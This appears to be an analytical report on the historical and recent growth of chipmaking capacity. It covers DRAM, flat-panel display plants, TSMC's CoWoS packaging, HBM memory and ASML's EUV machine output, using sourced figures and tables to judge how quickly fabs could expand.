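From 1978 to 1986, Japan's share of DRAM sales rose from just under 30% to 75%, or about 12% a year, while the American share fell about 14% a year. If the world's DRAM wafer output grew 15% a year and each country's share of wafers matched its share of sales, Japanese output would have grown 29% a year and American output would have shrunk slightly. Using the Japanese rate as a record for chipmaking would then overestimate world growth by a factor of two. Korea's growth rate can mislead in the same way. If producers with a fifth of world capacity expand 30% a year and the others don't expand, world capacity grows only 6%.

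Displacing rivals was also easier than adding to the world total would have been. In 1989 Korean chipmakers imported 97% of their equipment, from toolmakers that had been supplying the older producers. Samsung bought its early 8-inch equipment during a recession, when toolmakers were short of orders and gave large discounts. Its 8-inch lines produced 1.8 times the output of 6-inch lines at 1.2 times the cost, instead of the usual 1.4 times. In a worldwide surge, every chipmaker would want the same machines at once, and toolmakers would have no reason to offer discounts.

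Chipmakers also had spare capacity for most of this period. They used between 43% and 78% of their wafer capacity from 1978 to 1992, according to industry figures that Irwin and Klenow cite. The economist Kenneth Flamm was confident that DRAM makers were short of capacity only from mid-1988 to mid-1989. The growth in DRAM output, like that in munitions, therefore probably reflects demand more than the limits of the factories.

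A new entrant in AI chips would help only if it added to world output. If Samsung or Intel won orders from TSMC, buyers would have another supplier but no more chips. Korea's 30% annual growth in wafer output still shows that a group of chipmakers with access to equipment can expand at about twice the 14% a year that SEMI projects for leading-edge logic. World output could grow that fast only if toolmakers expanded too.

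High profits during the DRAM boom of 1993 to 1995 led Korean firms to invest heavily, and by the end of 1995 there was more DRAM than buyers wanted. Prices collapsed in 1996, and chipmakers were losing money by 1997. Supply caught up with demand within about three years, partly because chipmakers improved their production methods as well as adding new lines.

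## Flat-panel display factories in Korea, Taiwan and China

The display industry went through a similar succession of newcomers, and its factories resemble chip factories more closely than other mass-production factories do. They make panels for televisions, laptops and phones in clean rooms, using machines that deposit thin films and pattern them by lithography. In the industry's fastest three years, from 2003 to 2006, the area of large panels shipped worldwide grew about 62% a year. Much of that growth came from processing larger sheets of glass, a method chipmakers cannot copy.

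Most panels are liquid-crystal displays (LCDs). A factory builds millions of transistors on one sheet of glass and prints red, green and blue filters on another. It puts liquid crystal between the two sheets, seals them together and cuts the result into panels. Newer OLED panels, whose pixels give off their own light, also need a sheet of transistors. The industry measures capacity by the area of glass its plants can process.

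### Three waves of newcomers

Japanese factories made over 95% of these LCDs in 1996, according to Hart in *Flat Panel Displays*. Samsung and LG had begun volume production in Korea in 1995. After Japan's stock and property bubble burst, most Japanese firms could not raise the money for new plants, but the Korean firms could. Korea became the largest producer in 2001 according to Hart, or in 2003 according to Semenza in *The Display Industry*.

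Taiwanese companies entered the industry in large numbers in 1999, after signing technology agreements with Japanese firms such as Toshiba and Matsushita. *台湾TFT-LCD産業の発展メカニズム*, 赤羽's study of how Taiwan caught up, explains that the Japanese firms wanted a cheaper production base to compete with Korea. Some of these firms also agreed to buy part of the output. In 2004 Korea made 46% of the world's panels and Taiwan 44%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Korea and Taiwan battle for TFT-LCD domination*.

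China was the last of the three to expand. It had 3.7% of world LCD capacity in about 2009, according to Shanghai Daily's *China set for bigger LCD mark globally*. Its share reached 10% in 2012 and 34% in 2017, when it passed Korea (China Electronics News, 2021). Counterpoint Research's *Display Fab Utilization Holds Firm but Market Dynamics Are Shifting* reports that Chinese plants now process nearly 75% of the world's display glass.

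### Capacity by country

The table's 2005 figures are based on a quarterly world capacity of 7.6 million square metres, from HDTV Magazine's *TFT LCD Supply/Demand, Capital Spending and Equipment Supplier Rankings* (2005). Each country's figure is that capacity multiplied by four, to get a yearly total, and then by the country's share of production. The 2016 and 2017 figures are estimates of large-panel capacity from I-Connect007's *China to Surpass South Korea in Large-Size LCD Panels Market*.

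| Capacity, million m² a year | Early 2005 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 14 | 83 | 71 |
| Taiwan | 13 | 70 | 73 |
| China | 0.1 | 73 | 88 |
| Japan and others | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| World | 30 | 243 | 247 |

China's panel capacity was 94 million square metres in 2017, by a count that includes small panels, and an industry estimate gives 180 million for 2020 (both from China Electronics News). China had about 55% of world capacity in 2020 (刘 2020, *中国大陆面板产能2020年预估占全球55%*). These 2020 figures imply a world total near 330 million, but the research firm DSCC expected the total to pass 300 million only in 2022 (Jeong, *Growing Concerns Over Display Oversupply... China's Onslaught Continues*). Growth rates that mix these counts are therefore approximate.

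### The best sustained growth

Shipments are the clearest record of the boom in large panels, and they rose about 4.2-fold between mid-2003 and mid-2006. TV Technology's *DisplaySearch reports record-setting quarter for LCD display shipments* gives 2.85 million square metres for the second quarter of 2004, up 64% in a year, which implies about 1.7 million in mid-2003. Widescreen Review (2006) gives 9.26 million for the third quarter of 2006, up 26% from the previous quarter, which implies about 7.3 million in mid-2006.

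| Producer | What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Output (rough estimate) | 1996 to 2001 or 2003 | 60–80% |
| World | Area of large panels shipped | mid-2003 to mid-2006 | 62% |
| World | Demand for LCD glass | 2005–2007 | 46% |
| China | Capacity | 2009–2012 | about 50% |
| China | Capacity | 2012–2017 | 32–37% |
| China | Capacity | 2015–2022 | 22% |
| World | Capacity | 2005–2017 | 19% |

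The estimate for Korea assumes that its share of output rose from at most 5% to at least a third while real sales of all flat panels grew 23% a year, Hart's average for 1990 to 2005. Taiwan kept a share of 40% or more during the boom, so its factories grew about as fast as the world total, or roughly 60% a year. The Chinese rates up to 2017 come from changes in China's share, assuming world capacity grew 7% a year to 2012 and 3% to 7% a year after that.

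According to Corning, the leading glass supplier, glass demand rose from slightly over 800 million square feet in 2005 (GlassOnWeb (2006)) to 1.2 billion in 2006 (GlassOnWeb (2007)) and about 1.7 billion in 2007 (GlassOnWeb (2008)). Capacity probably grew at a similar pace. DisplaySearch, the research firm cited by HDTV Magazine, expected capacity to double from early 2005 to early 2007, or 42% a year. Some of the 62% growth in shipments may therefore have come from fuller use of existing lines.

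The boom ended because there were too few buyers. Plants ran at full capacity in the first half of 2008 and at 60% by the fourth quarter, according to CENS's *Green Trend, Chinese Demand to Drive TFT-LCD Industry Growth in 2009*. Televisions had driven the growth, and sales of LCDs for televisions peaked in 2010, after households had replaced their old sets.

China kept building after that, but its growth largely displaced capacity elsewhere. When its large-panel capacity doubled in 2012, world capacity grew 7%, according to Digitimes. In 2017 Chinese capacity rose by a fifth, but world capacity rose only 1.3% because Korean companies were closing lines. Counterpoint Research's *China’s Share in Global Display Capacity to Reach 75% in 2028* projects 4% annual growth for China from 2023 to 2028. Combined with its forecast shares, that implies about 2% a year for the world.

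### How larger sheets multiplied output

The area of glass a display industry can process depends on three factors:

area per year = number of lines × sheets per line × area per sheet

The industry numbers its factories by generation, and each generation handles larger glass sheets. A new generation appeared every two to three years until about 2009. Deposition and etching machines treat a whole sheet at once, so a larger sheet yields more panel area per step.

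A fourth-generation line of 2000 used sheets of 680 by 880 millimetres. A sixth-generation line of 2004 used sheets of about 1,500 by 1,800. If each line processes 60,000 sheets a month, the comparison is:

| | Generation 4 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a sheet | 0.60 m² | 2.70 m² |
| Glass processed per year | 0.43 million m² | 1.94 million m² |
| 32-inch panels per sheet | 1 | 8 |

The newer line processes 4.5 times as much glass with the same number of sheets. It makes eight times as many 32-inch television panels, because the old sheet had room for only one and left more than half the glass unused. In 2003, before anyone had run a sixth-generation line, DisplaySearch estimated that depreciation per square metre of capacity would be 66% lower with the larger sheet, according to Vision Systems Design's *2003 TFT LCD equipment spending to rise 24%*. A line with 4.5 times the area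 would then cost about 1.5 times as much (4.5 × 0.34).

Larger sheets also forced engineers to change how they made panels. Factories had spread the light-sensitive coating by spinning the glass, as chipmakers spin wafers, but this was slow and risky with a metre-wide sheet half a millimetre thick. From the fifth generation, they applied the coating in one pass with a long bar. Filling a 40-inch panel with liquid crystal had taken about three days, and factories cut this sharply by dropping the liquid onto one sheet before joining it to the other.

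The number of glass sheets grew much more slowly than their total area. In 2006 Corning expected glass demand to rise from 0.8 to 1.4 billion square feet in two years, with sheets larger than the fifth generation rising from about 20% to 50% of the area. If smaller sheets averaged 1 square metre and larger ones 2.7, the number of sheets would have grown about 17% a year while the area grew 32%. Demand reached 1.7 billion square feet. On the same assumptions about sheet sizes, the number of sheets grew 29% a year while the area grew 46%.

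The number of sheets is the closest equivalent of wafer starts, so 17% to 29% is a fairer comparison for fabs than 46% or 62%. That range may still understate what the industry could have done, because without larger sheets, panel makers would have spent more of their money on extra lines.

China's later expansion offers another check, because much of it used sheets of one size. Chinese makers raised their capacity from 1 million to 4 million sheets a month between 2015 and 2022, counted as generation 8.5 sheets, according to *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy. That is growth of 22% a year for seven years from an already large base.

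### Why wafers have stayed at 300 mm

Panel makers needed larger glass because buyers wanted larger screens. A sixth-generation sheet holds six 37-inch panels but fewer 42-inch ones, so a company whose customers moved up a size wasted glass until it built a new plant. Hart points out that chips, by contrast, have tended to shrink. Chipmakers can get more chips from the same wafer by printing finer patterns, so they have changed wafer size much less often. They considered moving from 300 to 450 millimetres, which would have given 2.25 times the area, but never did.

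Larger wafers would also do little to increase the output of EUV lithography, the step that most limits production of leading-edge chips. An EUV machine exposes a wafer one small rectangle at a time, so a wafer with 2.25 times the area would take over twice as long to expose. Deposition and etching would become more productive, as they did in display plants, but each EUV machine would print roughly the same number of chips.

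Larger sheets eventually stopped being worthwhile for displays too. In 2009 Sharp opened a tenth-generation plant that used sheets of 2,880 by 3,130 millimetres, about 15 times the area of fourth-generation sheets. Each sheet could make six 70-inch panels, but too few people wanted screens of that size. It could also make eight 52-inch panels, compared with six from an eighth-generation sheet. No other company used sheets that large until BOE, China's largest panel maker, opened a plant with slightly larger ones in 2018.

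### How Chinese cities paid for display plants

Chinese panel makers kept building factories in years when the industry lost money because governments took on much of the cost. When BOE built a fifth-generation line in Beijing, the city and the state-owned China Development Bank assembled nine banks to lend it $740 million, according to Cliffipedia's *BOE Technology*. Beijing also lent BOE money itself, converted that loan into shares and later sold them at a profit. In 2008 the city of Hefei paid $3.5 billion for a controlling stake in the company.

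Pamir Consulting estimates that the state covers 50% to 70% of investment costs, including through share purchases and discounts on loans, land and infrastructure, according to a news story by Nellis. ITIF's *Comments to the USITC* (2025) puts local subsidies at up to 85% of a plant's cost. Both estimates include support other than grants. ITIF puts BOE's recorded subsidies from 2010 to 2021 at $3.9 billion, little more than half the $6.95 billion cost of its 2018 plant. Most of the help must have come as share purchases and cheap credit, some of which the governments could recover.

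From 2016 to 2020 Chinese companies spent nearly 800 billion yuan (about $120 billion) on 29 display lines, or roughly $4 billion each. If governments covered 60%, they put in about $70 billion over five years, more than TSMC plans to invest in 2026. Local governments backed solar makers in much the same way. This support removed panel makers' fear that a new factory would sit empty, a fear that still makes TSMC cautious, but it also let them build more capacity than buyers would pay for.

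### How a display plant compares with a fab

ITIF finds that the processes for making displays and chips are nearly 70% alike, and considers display plants at least as costly and complex as fabs for 7- to 10-nanometre chips. This is plausible for cost but doubtful for complexity, because the two industries work at very different scales.

| | Large LCD plant | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment between layers | within a few micrometres | within a few nanometres |
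| Process | a handful of patterned layers | thousands of steps |
| Time to build | about 1 year, or up to 3–4 for the largest | 2–3 years |
| Time to reach good yields | about 6 months | 1–2 years |
| Cost | $1.5–7 billion | over $30 billion |
| Lithography suppliers | three | one for EUV |

赤羽 considers panel processes easier than chip processes and notes that a chip engineer can set up a transistor line for displays. Panels are harder in one respect, because a single defect can waste more of the output. A speck of dust that ruins one of 60 processors on a wafer wastes under 2% of the wafer's output, while one that ruins a 70-inch panel wastes a sixth of the sheet. Panel makers can tolerate much larger specks than chipmakers can, because panel transistors are much larger.

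Newcomers learned quickly because they acquired much of the skill by buying the machines. Toolmakers' engineers worked beside the panel maker's staff for months to raise the yield on a new line, then built what they had learned into the next machines, which they sold to all panel makers. Taiwan was four years behind Japan with the first generation of glass, one year behind with the fourth and level with the leaders by the fifth. One Taiwanese company told 赤羽 that it stayed six to twelve months behind its rivals so that they would find the faults first. By the late 2000s the leading panel makers had begun to keep toolmakers' engineers away from the work of raising yields.

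Even display makers had few suppliers of lithography machines. 赤羽 lists Canon, Nikon and Hitachi High-Technologies, all Japanese. Yet the equipment industry as a whole expanded quickly, with spending on LCD equipment rising from about $3.8 billion in 2001 to at least $10 billion in 2004, or 38% a year, according to DisplaySearch. Having only three lithography suppliers did not limit panel makers to the pace at which chip fabs expand. However, display lithography machines needed only micrometre precision, and buyers could turn to the other two suppliers if one could not fill an order.

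## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory since 2023

Packaging has grown faster than any other stage of chipmaking during the AI boom. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has roughly doubled every year since the end of 2023. One of its newest packaging plants is a former display factory that it took over from the Taiwanese company Innolux. HBM output has also risen quickly, but largely because memory makers switched lines from ordinary DRAM.

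### How fast CoWoS capacity has grown

TSMC gives growth rates for CoWoS but no wafer counts, so all the counts below are estimates. Epoch AI took its ranges from SemiWiki and the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. The next column gives the figures equipment makers told DIGITIMES in July 2026, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The multiples use the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges up to 2025 and the equipment makers' figures after that.

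| CoWoS wafers a month, end of year | Epoch AI | Equipment makers | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | not stated | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | over 30,000 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | not stated | over 130,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | not stated | at least 200,000 | 1.5 |

If TSMC reaches the 130,000 wafers a month forecast for December 2026, its advanced packaging capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years, or 108% a year. The rate would be 101% if capacity in 2023 was at the top of Epoch AI's range, and 115% if it was at the bottom.

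TSMC's own statements fit these estimates. Chang and Chao (2026), in *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, report that executives expect packaging capacity to grow more than 80% a year from 2022 through 2027, an increase of at least 19-fold. Growth of 80% a year to 200,000 wafers in 2027 implies about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible if TSMC had 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023. Jun He, the vice president in charge of packaging, said in August 2026 that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled each year for three years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

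Estimates of CoWoS capacity for the next two years differ widely. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) projects 260,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, up 41% a year from 130,000. In July, optimists in the market hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 a year earlier than that, according to Eastmoney. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027, more than double. The 106,000 figure may be a yearly average, since a steady rise from 70,000 to 130,000 averages 100,000.

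DIGITIMES estimates that TSMC's customers will need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. To average that much, TSMC would have to go from 130,000 wafers a month to about 230,000 by December 2027, a 77% increase.

Earlier forecasts of CoWoS capacity were far too low. In 2024 TSMC planned to expand by over 60% a year until at least 2026, which AnandTech calculated would more than quadruple the 2023 level. That implies about 60,000 wafers a month, less than half of what TSMC now expects. DIGITIMES forecast growth of more than 50% a year from 2023 to 2028, which implies about 110,000 wafers a month in 2028. TSMC should pass that level in 2026.

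SEMI, by contrast, predicted total 300 mm wafer capacity three years ahead to within a few percent. Most fabs that will open within three years are already under construction, so a forecaster can count them, but TSMC can decide to expand packaging and have the new lines running well within three years.

### Why packaging could expand so quickly

The wiring that connects the processor to the HBM in a CoWoS package is coarser than the processor's own wiring. TSMC's 2022 annual report describes it as "sub-micron", or under a thousandth of a millimetre, while the finest features on a leading-edge chip are tens of times smaller. TSMC can print it with older lithography machines and does not need EUV.

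Packaging plants can also use existing buildings. Shilov cites a DIGITIMES report that the former Innolux factory will exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, which would be almost a third of TSMC's total. At new sites, construction crews work around the clock, according to Eastmoney.

Packaging tools now take seven to nine months to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that the surge has lengthened the wait from three to six months to as much as eight. TSMC has placed this year's orders at existing prices instead of bargaining for discounts, apparently because it cares more about getting the tools on time.

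New packaging lines also reach full output sooner than fabs, because few packages fail. TSMC's largest CoWoS product in volume production yields above 98%, so engineers don't need a year or two to find and remove defects. Closer work with suppliers has cut the development time for each new CoWoS generation from about two years to one.

Packaging is also cheaper to expand. TSMC set aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 investment budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. If this money pays for the 70,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity that TSMC is expected to add in 2027, each wafer of monthly capacity costs about $90,000 to $180,000. Advanced processes get 70% to 80% of the budget, and JPMorgan expects TSMC to add 117,000 wafers a month of chip capacity in 2027, according to UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. That works out at $360,000 to $440,000 per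 wafer of monthly capacity. The comparison is rough because spending and new capacity don't match up neatly by year, but packaging seems to cost at most half as much.

Outside firms take some of the work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor, the two largest packaging contractors, to receive orders for 466,000 CoWoS-like wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. This would be about 18% of the combined total for the three companies. Much of the overflow is server processors, not AI chips.

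The contractors' contribution in 2026 is uncertain. DIGITIMES's figures imply about 85,000 wafers for the year, or 7,000 a month. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports institutional investors' estimate that contractors are adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity. The two figures can't both be right unless most of that capacity opens at the end of the year or stands idle. The investors' total of nearly 200,000 wafers a month for the industry in 2026 is therefore probably too high.

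Growth in CoWoS wafers also overstates growth in finished chips, because packages are getting larger. TSMC measures package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. Its largest package now in volume production covers 5.5 reticles, and it plans a 14-reticle package for 2028. That package would take up about 2.5 times as much of a wafer, although it would also hold more processors and memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

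By the second half of 2026 packaging capacity was close to demand, but how close is unclear. In July C.C. Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". In August He said the company was "very close" to meeting demand, and that the next shortages would be in memory and the boards beneath the packages. TSMC is still considering a price rise of up to 20%, so customers are probably still short of CoWoS.

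### How much HBM the memory makers can produce

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 32% and Micron 18%, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Micron's HBM Target Challenge to Samsung* (2026). No Chinese company can make it in volume yet.

Micron estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory grew 94%, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. These are sales figures, so they reflect changes in price as well as volume. Wafer counts are a better measure of manufacturing capacity, but they come from the trade press and don't cover every producer.

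Micron made about 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and plans to add up to 60,000 by the end of 2026, with a target of about 100,000, slightly more than double the 2025 level (권, 2026, *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*). Samsung's HBM wafer output may rise 39%, from about 180,000 a month in 2026 to 250,000 in 2027, according to an industry estimate (卜, 2026, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*). Samsung could overtake SK Hynix in HBM market share that year (Chen, 2026, *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*). SK Hynix has sold almost all its DRAM and HBM output up to 2029 and estimates that HBM demand is about twice supply (CNews, 2026, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*).

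Memory output may grow more slowly than the number of wafers. Samsung says its next two generations will use larger chips with more layers of wiring, so each wafer will produce fewer chips. Revenue will grow much faster than either if the average HBM price rises 121% in 2027, as TrendForce expects. At that price, if the number of wafers rises 50% and each holds as much memory as before, sales would more than triple.

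### What switching did to ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same wafer capacity, so a memory maker can increase HBM output by making less ordinary DRAM. Kim Taewoo, a Samsung executive, expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20% in 2026.

How much of the increase comes from switching depends on how fast total DRAM capacity grows. If HBM's share of wafers rises from s₀ to s₁ while total capacity grows at rate g, then

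growth in HBM wafers = (s₁ / s₀) × (1 + g) − 1

growth in ordinary DRAM wafers = ((1 − s₁) / (1 − s₀)) × (1 + g) − 1

The table uses shares of 20% and 30%.

| Growth in DRAM capacity | HBM wafers | Ordinary DRAM wafers | Extra HBM wafers that come from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +53% | −11% | 81% |
| 10% | +65% | −4% | 23% |
| 14% | +71% | 0% | none |

SEMI expects capacity for all memory, including flash storage, to grow 2% in 2027. If DRAM grows at the same rate, about four-fifths of the additional HBM wafers will come from lines that now make ordinary DRAM. Memory makers would have to expand DRAM capacity by 14% in one year to meet the HBM forecast without cutting ordinary DRAM.

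Switching also reduces total memory output, because a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. In the 2% case, world DRAM output in gigabytes would fall about 6%, before any gains from denser designs. 卜 suggests that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM could be two to three times as large as the change in HBM's share. This is an overestimate, because with constant total capacity a ten-point shift removes 12.5% of ordinary DRAM wafers, and the threefold ratio affects only how much HBM the industry gets in return.

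The shift has raised memory prices for makers of phones and computers. Samsung expects world smartphone shipments to fall more than 10% in 2026. TSMC said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, and its smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter. Cancelled phone production may free some logic wafers for AI chips.

Higher prices for ordinary memory have also made switching to HBM less attractive to memory makers. In the first quarter of 2026, a common type of server memory began to earn more per wafer than HBM, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). Samsung has reportedly asked for over $4 a gigabit for its newest HBM, more than three times the price of the previous generation, though this is not a final contract price. Each wafer AI companies win makes the remaining ordinary memory scarcer and more valuable,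 so they have to keep raising their bids.

Higher spending has produced few extra memory wafers so far. According to *Cursa pentru inteligență artificială golește fabricile de cipuri* (2026), Samsung increased its chip investment by 62% in 2026 but does not expect this to raise its output of advanced memory much, and it predicts a shortage into 2028.

### How much of each component AI chips use

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

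1. Epoch AI divides each company's chip revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips and parts that went into stock.
2. It multiplies the number of chips by what each one needs, such as the area of the processor, the gigabytes of HBM and the number of packages that fit on a CoWoS wafer, and allows for failures.
3. It divides the result by world supply.

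Epoch AI's figures for world supply are also estimates. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed wafer price, then scales up to include other producers. For CoWoS it interpolates linearly between yearly counts, and for HBM it uses Micron's sales figures. Because components are made weeks before chips ship, it shifts each supply period back by 8 or 16 weeks. The resulting estimates are 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM.

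Each input could be wrong, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. In these runs, estimated demand for CoWoS in 2025 almost never exceeds supply, and estimated demand for HBM exceeds it about 5% of the time. The yearly shares are more reliable than the quarterly ones. In late 2024, for instance, about 38% of HBM went to buyers outside the four companies, which fits reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect.

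Errors of this kind are far too small to explain the gap between 12% and 90%. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM, not logic wafers, held back AI chip production in 2025.

Epoch AI's published estimates of AI's share of advanced logic wafers stop at the end of 2025, but its figures allow a rough update. AI chips used about 400,000 of these wafers in 2025. CoWoS capacity averaged about 100,000 wafers a month in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 supply. If AI's use of logic wafers also doubled, and total advanced output grew 18%, as SEMI projected for leading-edge capacity, AI's share would be about 20%. Shilov reports that TSMC expects its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 82% a year. Growth at that rate in 2026 would bring the share to about 18%. The lower figure is probably closer, because server processors have begun to compete for CoWoS.

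### Whether these are precedents for fabs

TSMC has expanded packaging and logic in the same years, for many of the same customers. By its own figures, CoWoS capacity will grow at least 19-fold from 2022 to 2027, while its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity grows about threefold, or 25% a year. (Focus Taiwan gave the 25% rate for the 3-nanometre process alone, but Shilov's version is more plausible, since TSMC had barely started making 3-nanometre chips in 2022.)

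Demand explains part of this difference. When AI used only 12% of advanced wafers, TSMC could serve AI customers by giving them wafers that would otherwise have gone to phone makers, so it had little reason to build fabs faster. It had no such reserve of packaging lines, and the comparison therefore exaggerates how much harder fabs are to expand. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add chip capacity in 2027 and 2028 at two to three times its historical average yearly rate, which suggests that the company is starting to expand logic production faster in response to demand.

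Fabs cannot expand as quickly as CoWoS packaging did because they take long to build, ramp up slowly and need EUV machines. Packaging is more like the assembly of solar cells and modules. In both, companies could buy tools from many suppliers and open a plant within a year. The growth of packaging is therefore a fair precedent for other late stages of chip production, such as testing, but a poor one for leading-edge wafers.

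HBM is made in fabs, and the newest kinds need EUV machines, but its growth is mostly evidence of how fast companies can convert fabs they already own. Logic chipmakers have similar room to convert their fabs. TSMC can cheaply convert 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips because 85% to 90% of the tools are the same.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is a better test of how fast memory makers can add fabs. It runs three fabs that can each make around 100,000 wafers a month, and projects under construction or seeking finance could take its total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Doubling in three years would mean growing 26% a year. The planned capacities rest largely on anonymous reports. CXMT also has no EUV machines, so its expansion doesn't show how quickly memory makers that depend on them could add fabs.

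## Production of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

ASML, the sole maker of EUV machines, sold 48 in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 of its main type in 2026. It plans to increase its capacity by 30% in 2027, but says its customers will want more machines than that.

An EUV machine prints a chip's pattern on a wafer one layer at a time. It produces light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, reflects it off a patterned mask and focuses it on the wafer with mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb the light. Nearly all the machines sold so far have a low numerical aperture (low-NA). The newer High-NA machines gather light over a wider angle and print finer lines.

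### Machines made each year

| Year | EUV machines | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 30 | output, by a rough estimate |
| 2022 | about 55 | shipments, as ASML put them that April |
| 2024 | 44 | sales, including 2 High-NA |
| 2025 | 48 | sales, including 4 High-NA |
| 2026 | about 65 | expected low-NA shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned low-NA capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | low-NA capacity under study |

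The sales figures come from ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report. The later figures are based on the plan ASML (2026) published in July, which adds 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. The 2020 figure is the least reliable. It comes from a trade article, reposted in the forum thread *END OF THE ROAD FOR ASML?*, that put 90 machines a year at three times the 2020 level.

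ASML shipped its first machine for high-volume production in 2018. Output grew about 35% a year from 2020 to 2022 and slipped over the next three years. From 2020 to 2025 it grew about 10% a year on average, less than the 14% that SEMI projects for leading-edge wafer capacity.

Output is rising much faster in 2026. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, called the 65 shipments an increase of more than 50%, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The increase is 48% from the 44 low-NA machines sold in 2025. If ASML also makes both of the later increases, low-NA output will grow about 36% a year from 2025 to 2028. That is close to the best five-year rate for solar wafer factories, but output would still be far below the 200 machines a year that would change the Samsung engineer's mind about chip capacity.

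### The plan for 90 machines

ASML once expected to be making many more machines by now. In 2021 it aimed to make 70 EUV machines a year in 2025. In November 2022 ASML (2022) told investors that in 2025 or 2026 it would raise its yearly capacity to 90 EUV machines and 600 deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind that prints coarser patterns. The 90 were all low-NA machines, according to ASML's *Exhibit 99.2* (2022). ASML also planned capacity for 20 High-NA machines by 2027 or 2028.

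In 2025, ASML sold about half as many low-NA machines as it had planned to be able to make. Its 2026 capacity is 72% of its target of 90 machines a year, which it now plans to pass in 2028, about two years late.

Weak demand explains much of the shortfall. Memory makers cut back sharply in 2023, and demand outside AI was still subdued in early 2025. ASML's sales of DUV machines, which are much simpler to build, fell from 374 in 2024 to 279 in 2025, less than half the capacity it had planned. Customers also needed fewer EUV machines because each new one was more productive. In the *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said it expected advanced chipmakers to add about 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of machines.

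If ASML and its suppliers had built all the planned capacity by 2025, about half of it would have stood idle that year. The low output of those years is therefore weak evidence of how fast ASML could expand with firm orders. The increase of nearly 50% in 2026 is better evidence, though it covers only one year and followed a slump.

### What limits production

ASML designs and assembles the machines, but its suppliers make most of the parts. The mirrors, made by the German company Carl Zeiss, are the hardest part to buy elsewhere. ASML considers a second source for such unusual components uneconomic, according to a blog post on longform.social that cites ASML's 2025 accounts. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, to finance Zeiss's investment. The post concludes that Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's. The loans suggest that ASML had to take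 on part of the financial risk of expanding mirror production.

The light source is the main limit on each machine's speed, because a brighter source exposes each layer in less time. In its *Strategic report*, ASML says it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025 and calls this a critical step toward faster machines.

Floor space does not seem to be the immediate limit on assembly. ASML can carry out its planned increases in existing buildings without new clean rooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of ASML's July call. If a machine takes four to five months to assemble, as the Samsung engineer says, ASML has about 24 under assembly at any time when it makes 65 a year, and would have about 41 at 110 a year. It must therefore have spare room, perhaps from preparing for 90 machines, or expect to assemble each one faster.

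Raising output also takes skilled people. Fouquet credited the higher output of 2026 to suppliers, factory staff and the teams that install machines at customers' sites. ASML says it is enlarging its teams to keep up with its customers (ASML, 2026).

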